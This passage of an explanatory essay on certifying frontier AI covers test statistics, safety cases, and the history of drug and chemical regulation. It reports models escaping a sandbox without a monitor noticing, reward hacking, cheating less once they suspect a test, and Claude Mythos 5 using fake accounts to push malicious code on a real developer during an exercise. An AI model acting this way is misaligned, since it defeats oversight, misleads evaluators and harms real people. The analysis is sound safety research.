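The arithmetic assumes that each trial gives the model a real chance to fail. To test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, testers have to draw it out with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. Weak testing finds nothing whether or not the model has the ability. OpenAI therefore separates tests of whether a model can plausibly do something from tests of its safeguards. It also wants evaluators to check for refusals, which can hide an ability, and for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring and gets credit for something it hasn't done.

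How refusals are counted can change a test result a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out unnoticed 45 per cent of the time, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures to escape would have lowered the 45 per cent to about 16. AISI left refusals out, which is right for measuring ability, since the model might not refuse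 a different prompt. An estimate of how often the model would escape in ordinary use would have to include them.

Skilled testers can learn far more from each trial. Kaur imagines a procedure that brings out harmful behaviour in 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails once on a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts testing for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A high success rate alone doesn't make a good test, because if the procedure succeeded against 90 per cent of both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence of safety. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and measuring them for frontier models would require a supply of models that testers already knew to be dangerous or safe.

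### Testing on real use

Trials also have to resemble how the model will be used. Levy and Perl cite work in which trivial changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A failure rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

The most direct remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with the new model's behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

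Their forecasts mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst miss was 21-fold, for one form of reward hacking in GPT-5.4, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. On the researchers' main measure, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. An earlier model's record is therefore good prior evidence when behaviour stays the same, but a certifier worries mostly about changes in behaviour.

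The method also cannot reliably detect very rare events. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 3 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 trials in which no misbehaviour appears.

Testers can fix or plan for the kinds of failure they have seen, but new kinds raise a separate difficulty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that hasn't yet appeared. A developer can check the estimate after every trial and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee as repeated checking normally would. But the developer must draw its test tasks from the ones the model will meet after release, or know how the two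 differ, and must have a reliable way to recognise a failure. The result also bounds only how often a new type of failure will occur, not how serious it would be.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is or may be testing it, could undermine every method described so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

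UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A clean result can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 per cent of real uses but never when it suspected a test, and that it suspected one in 96 per cent of trials. Only 120 of 3,000 trials would then be informative, and the chance that all 120 were clean would be 0.99¹²⁰, or 30 per cent. A certifier who applied the rule of three to all 3,000 would conclude that the model misbehaved less than once in 1,000 uses, when the true rate was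 ten times higher. Running more trials of the same kind is an inefficient way to make up the difference, and it doesn't help at all if the model suspects every one.

That is the worst case. The 96 per cent figure measures how often the possibility came up, not how often the model was sure or acted differently because of it. A model could suspect a test just as often in real use and behave the same way there as in trials. Certifiers need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence is mixed.

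According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states. They found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way those choices went, or how far, and a certifier can't correct the results without that information.

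A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

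*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but models scored much higher when told the test's real purpose and much lower when told a wrong one. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer, and no standard adjustment to the scores would correct for both.

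Detecting a model's suspicion is also likely to get harder. Evaluators often look for it in the reasoning a model writes down before acting, but models can increasingly do without written reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

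Replaying real conversations helps here, since Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in normal use. But the method requires a stock of real conversations, and no developer has a log of ordinary sessions in which a model had a realistic chance to sabotage its own company. Developers would have to imitate such sessions, and a suspicious model looks for convincing imitations.

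### Letting others repeat the test

Outsiders can judge a result properly only if they can rerun the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a result matters more, but with frontier AI they often disclose less. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, while a finding that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may be reported in a few sentences without a protocol.

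They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim in a paper and the evidence needed to check it. Authors would normally publish their prompts, code and scoring rules. If publishing them would be dangerous, authors would show them to confidential reviewers instead, and the claim would carry somewhat less weight. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model was below a risk threshold or ready for release.

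The last rule would suit a certifier because it lets dangerous tests stay secret but gives secret tests less weight. A conference, though, has no authority over the safety reports that developers publish themselves. Publishing prompts also makes later clean results weaker evidence, because developers may train on the prompts, deliberately or not. Repeating a test confirms only that the original count was right, since ten teams that run the same 520 prompts have not run 5,200 independent trials.

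### Presence and absence

A few failures can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour that thousands of clean trials could not rule out. In a hacking exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The nine bad runs proved that the behaviour existed and put its rate in that exercise at roughly 10 to 35 per cent. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was below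 about 7 per cent.

The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated form for AISI and found that the model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the change.

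*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a single failure shows that failure is possible, not that the failure rate is above a given limit. For a dangerous ability, showing that it is possible is usually enough, because whoever has the model can try the same prompt again. If a procedure for detecting the ability gives a false alarm 1 time in 100, by Kaur's reasoning a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. When the ability is rare and hard to draw out, a clean result hardly changes those odds.

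Tests therefore support refusing a model more easily than approving it, unless the failures in question would be common. A few hundred well-chosen trials without a failure can show that a model fails less than once in 100 uses, provided it behaves the same way outside the test. A clean record is not enough if a harmful behaviour would matter even at one in a million uses, or if the model would hide it from testers. The safety case then also needs other evidence, such as how the model works internally or what it can access, and an argument that the combined evidence is sufficient.

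## Safety cases: structured arguments that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a test report records 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the developer has to explain in the safety case why that result, along with whatever else they know, justifies letting the system operate.

Safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. An Act of that year requires operators of nuclear sites to hold a licence, and the licence requires them to keep a safety case. Other industries adopted the method after disasters. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* cites those at the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Companies had usually shown that a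 plant was safe by following detailed design rules, but the accidents suggested that a company could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong.

### What goes into one

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts safety cases to frontier models. It divides a safety case into four components and illustrates them with an imaginary chatbot.

| Component | What the developer sets out | Example |
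|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its safeguards and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Arguments | Claims that together imply the objectives | The model lacks every ability it would need to cause such an event |
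| Evidence | Facts that support the claims | Test results, expert opinion, a report from outside testers who played the attacker |

The paper offers its sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that a case built on it would be sound. It recommends that reviewers assume a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Someone other than the case's author reviews it, and then a company's board or a regulator decides.

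The scope also gives the case an expiry date, which a bare test result doesn't have. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

### A case worked through

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In simplified form, it runs like this:

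- Top claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally.
  - Claim about what harm requires: a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
    - Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Claim about the model: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
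    - Evidence: poor results on test tasks that stand in for each ability.

The top claim follows if both lower claims are true. An assessor should challenge the claim about what harm requires, because every test in the case bears on the other claim, that the model is clumsy. If a clumsy model could also cause severe harm, proving that this model is clumsy wouldn't show that it is safe.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues challenged DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need equal skill. The reviewers found two accidents that count against this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain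 alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Each accident required only access to an important system and a failure of routine checks, with no stealth involved.

Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was below the $1 billion minimum the reviewers set for severe financial harm. But CrowdStrike is enough on its own. DeepMind could reply by showing that it checks changes more strictly than CrowdStrike did, or by limiting the top claim to uses in which one bad change can't spread so far. The reviewers couldn't tell how far a change might spread, because "internal" use could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

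They also judged the test results to be only weak evidence that the model lacked either ability in real use. But more testing could not have exposed the gap in the claim about what harm requires. They found it by reading carefully, in a review that took six people about a day a week for three months.

### Four reasons a model might be safe

DeepMind made an inability argument, one of four kinds that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes. The paper compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference).

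To make an inability argument, testers list the ways a model or its users could cause a catastrophe. They then devise harmless tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do, such as finding weaknesses in a login system, and train the model on human demonstrations of them. If the model still fails, it probably can't cause the catastrophe either. Clymer and colleagues rated this evidence as strong but expected the argument to stop working as models improved. It no longer works for hacking by the most capable models, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's exercise in July 2026. It still works for weaker models, and for particular harms that a strong model is far from being able to cause.

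In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model is capable and perhaps hostile, and claims that the restrictions on it will hold anyway. Testers check this claim by acting as a model trying to get around its monitors. Control arguments are now the most usable kind for a highly capable model, but they work only if nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A stolen copy runs without the restrictions. For the same reason, a company that publishes its model's weights can't make a control argument.

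Two of the three arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated highest overall depend on monitoring what the model does or reading the reasoning it writes down. Both have become harder since 2024, as AISI's sandbox and mathematics tests showed. A certifier would therefore need fresh evidence about the controls for each new model.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't. The developer has to show that the model behaves well in a wide range of situations and will continue to do so after release. It also has to rule out that the model is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances, and evaluation awareness has made it harder. Good behaviour in tests can support a control argument, but it isn't yet sufficient on its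 own for a high-stakes safety case.

Deference means accepting another AI system's judgment that the model is safe. Developers may need this once models produce work faster than people can check it. But the certifier would first have to establish that the AI adviser was honest, so deference still depends on a trustworthiness argument.

### How much confidence the whole case deserves

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Anyone who doubts a step in the argument records the doubt in the case as a "defeater". That step and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, then count as unsupported. To restore support, someone has to refute the doubt, change the system or the argument to address it, or assess the remaining risk and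 openly accept it. The CrowdStrike accident is a defeater for DeepMind's case. DeepMind had listed several others, but the reviewers complained that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

People who have built a system tend to look for evidence that it works, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outside challengers whose job is to find flaws. Clymer and colleagues would go further and have outside experts write an opposing "risk case", as in a trial. They suggest that regulators pay for this, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the developer's safety case.

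Barrett, Fox and colleagues try to put a number on confidence in a small fragment of a safety case. The fragment is the claim that a developer would take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the model down within one more. These steps and the assumptions that connect them to the evidence make up seven components. The researchers give the components illustrative probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9, which multiply to 0.17. To reach 95 per cent overall, each component would need about 99.3 per cent, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

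The product can be badly misleading even if the guesses behind it are accurate. Multiplying them assumes that the components are independent, but one overstretched team might be responsible for detection, revision and shutdown. Without that assumption, the chance that all seven components hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the figure for the weakest component.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives more thorough cases lower scores. Seven steps at 0.99 each give 0.93, while twenty give 0.82, even though the longer case may only spell out what the shorter one assumed. A developer who overlooks a hazard gets a better score than one who records it. The product also differs from the chance that the system is safe, because it measures the chance that every step is right, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is flawed.

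Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems. The figures are more useful for deciding what to work on. In the example, resolving a doubt about detection would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving one about shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. The team should probably start with detection, unless that would take much more effort.

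### A complaint from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that writers on AI mostly describe a case that a developer assembles for a finished model, which amounts to saying that the model is safe because nobody has found a problem with it. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing and update it until they retire the system. They trust an aircraft engine because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just the final tests.

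They also object to some of the details, such as a published template that uses evidence to directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They are also unimpressed by the proposal to review risk cases alongside safety cases, because the people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

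Their remedy is to start with hazards. For each one, the developer first tries to remove it, then makes it less likely or less harmful, and finally records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. If the hazard is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could filter the training data, train the model to refuse, restrict who can use it, and watch for misuse after release. The safety case would contain evidence from every stage.

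The complaint is fair to most of the published work, though less so to Buhl and colleagues, who had already advised developers to start the case during design and update it after release. The remedy may achieve less for AI than it has for aircraft, because engineers know a good deal about how a thicker part changes a wing's strength, while AI developers have no comparable understanding of how a training decision changes a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions would give a certifier something to examine before training, but it would prove only that the developer took care, not that the care worked.

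### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in 2009, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

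*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the manufacturer. Nobody at the Nimrods' base took part, and very few people there knew the case existed. The case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly dealt with, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

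Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review, which blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire. By the rule of three, even 30 years without such a fire would have been compatible with an average of one every ten years.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, while auditors checked the procedure and ignored the substance. He called the result "paper safety". He still considered safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them, provided they were short and written in-house with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that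 writers would stop assuming safety, but the armed forces kept the old name. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to teach common mistakes.

AI has made it easier to produce safety cases that are convincing only on paper. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI can write a coherent safety case that no human properly understands, while developers are in a hurry to release. They would require the decision-maker to show that they can explain the argument, predict how the system would behave and challenge the case's assumptions. They designed tests of this understanding for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet given them to anyone.

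Defenders of the method reply that the Nimrod safety case was an example of the method done badly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Review's finding that XV230 would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care. British military practice also guards against careless work. Under a UK government procedure, an independent safety assessor reviews whether the results are reasonable, and a regulator decides whether to approve the activity.

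The Nimrod case weakens that reply because it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. The Review gave QinetiQ a share of the responsibility, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, so independent status clearly isn't enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did better partly because they set out to show that the system was unsafe. It is unknown whether assessors usually do that well, since Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

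### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators ask an operator to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means that the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs £10 billion, so the average loss is £1 million a year. A new monitor would halve the chance and so save £500,000 a year. If the monitor costs £750,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test rejects it, but ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") probably requires it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. If it costs £50 million, the operator can leave it out. With a fixed risk threshold of 1 in 1,000 a year, the system would already pass, and the operator wouldn't have to buy the monitor even if it cost £100.

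ALARP alone has the opposite weakness, because it could allow a very dangerous system if nobody had invented an affordable safeguard. Regulators in several industries therefore combine the two, as Buhl and colleagues describe. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, risk below a lower limit requires no further reduction, and ALARP applies in between.

It is difficult to apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to frontier AI. Nuclear inspectors judge what is reasonably practicable largely by established good practice, and AI developers have little of that to go by. Extreme harms are also a problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way out. ALARP may not help, because it works only after somebody has put a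 finite value on the harm. If the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so a developer could never stop adding safeguards and release the model.

Somebody also has to set the upper limit on risk, because a safety case can't supply it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer and colleagues suggest, also as an example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during the period for which the approval lasts. If that period is a year, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000 for harms of roughly similar size. A developer who proved that the risk was 1 in 100,000 would meet Clymer's limit but not Buhl's. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Society hasn't decided, so the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to make up their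 own definition.

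## The record of drug, chemical and nuclear regulators: burdens of proof and delay

Regulators of drugs, chemicals and nuclear power have been deciding what is safe enough for decades, long enough to show the drawbacks of different rules. Their laws differ on who must prove what, how strong the proof must be, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides. This last difference has sometimes mattered as much as the standard of proof.

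| Law | Who must prove what | Standard | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | The company: the drug is safe | Some evidence of safety | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The drug goes on sale after 60 days |
| US drugs since 1962 | The company: the drug is safe and works | Adequate safety tests, and "substantial evidence" that it works | FDA | The drug stays off the market |
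| US chemicals already on sale | The agency: the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Substantial evidence, if anyone sues | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then the courts | The chemical stays on sale |
| New US chemicals, 1976–2016 | The agency: the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk | A reasonable basis for concern | EPA | The chemical goes on sale after 90 days |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | The agency must find the risk acceptable or impose limits | "Not likely" to pose an unreasonable risk | EPA | The chemical stays off the market |
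| EU chemicals | The company: must supply safety data | A complete file | European Chemicals Agency | The chemical can go on sale after three weeks |
| US nuclear reactors | The applicant: the public has adequate protection | Reasonable assurance | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Nobody may build or run the reactor |

### Drugs

Under a US law of 1938, a company sent the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency rejected it. This was still the law when thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. The drug never went on general sale in the United States. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, credits luck and the courage of Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who objected that the company hadn't tested the drug adequately. But companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with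 almost no supervision, and doctors had already received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. American women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

Congress changed the law in 1962. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may sell a new drug without an FDA approval in effect, so a company cannot start selling one just because the agency has not objected. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets the agency refuse a drug merely because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe.

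Drug applications grew accordingly. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Even so, a statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. In practice, the FDA has always accepted less than the best possible evidence.

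### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs with an active substance that nobody had sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He projected later introductions from their earlier relationship to the demand for medicine, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on drugs that didn't work, but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

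The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. It also said that Americans weren't missing any significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this last claim is close to a tautology, because a drug counted as known to be safe and effective only when the evidence satisfied the FDA.

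At the same hearings Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma could take when the American alternative was unsafe for them. By 1975 British doctors had found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. This one example shows how hard it is to estimate the benefits of a missing drug before many people have taken it, but it doesn't refute Peltzman's argument, which also covered drugs that companies never developed.

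A better test of his claim compares America with a country that shared its science and its alarm about thalidomide, but not its law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, uses Britain, which didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If America would have had the same decline as Britain without the 1962 law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The paper's more detailed models estimate that the law raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was over a third of the total rise in costs.

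Grabowski and colleagues' estimate is more believable than Peltzman's. Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model of demand couldn't explain, including the effects of any shortage of good research ideas and any new caution among doctors. Grabowski and colleagues made assumptions that probably understate the law's effect, and still found a large effect. But we can't tell from either study whether the law was worth it, because nobody knows how many disasters it prevented.

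Pressure from Congress also gave the FDA a reason to be slow, apart from the statute. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. Victims of a bad drug can testify, but patients whom a better drug would have saved usually don't know it. Congress was therefore asking only about L in the threshold formula.

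Seidman describes an extreme case at the FDA, which approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. According to FDA staff, one official with the power to block these drugs distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. Nobody had decided on a ban, and each application could in principle still succeed, but the effect was perpetual deferral. The deferral ended after William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared American and British drugs one by one, and FDA managers accepted that they had a problem. They had dismissed Peltzman's economics, but Wardell's evidence was of a kind they used themselves.

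### Deadlines and what they did to safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for accepting deadlines. The agency agreed to decide on at least 90 per cent of applications on time. The limit was six months for urgent drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for ordinary ones. A missed deadline put the agency's fees at risk, but it did not allow the drug to go on sale, as it had under the 60-day rule of 1938.

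Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 over the period studied in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues. The paper attributes about two-thirds of the fall between 1991 and 2002 to the fees and deadlines. The fees paid for more reviewers, so a deadline without fees might have achieved much less.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others to compare them with.

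Carpenter conceded some of the errors, said the FDA's own records had errors too, and published his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. With numbers this small, the four or five warnings that Carpenter admitted missing could change the result noticeably, though the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

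Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more harm, however, so this pattern could reflect the drugs rather than the deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) were 3.27 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers ran out of time for the final discussions about warnings and how to manage risks. The size of the effect remains uncertain because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, but approvals clearly bunched around the deadlines. For urgent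 drugs, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still do more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs had saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

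One drug, Vioxx, could reverse that result. The painkiller went on sale in 1999 and came off the market in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal. If each death shortened a life by 16 years, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life. A senior FDA official disputed the estimate, and nobody can show that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But a single mistake can outweigh years of good decisions, so an average over a period without such a mistake is weak evidence.

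### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) describes how the Act let tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale stay on the market without safety tests. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the Act left undefined, and then choose the "least burdensome" remedy. In most cases the agency also needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order safety tests.

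The Supreme Court imposed a similar burden on another agency in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Four of the nine justices, whose opinion controlled the outcome, said the agency first had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not" at the old limit. They added that a workplace could be safe without being free of risk, and that the agency could make cautious assumptions and didn't need scientific certainty.

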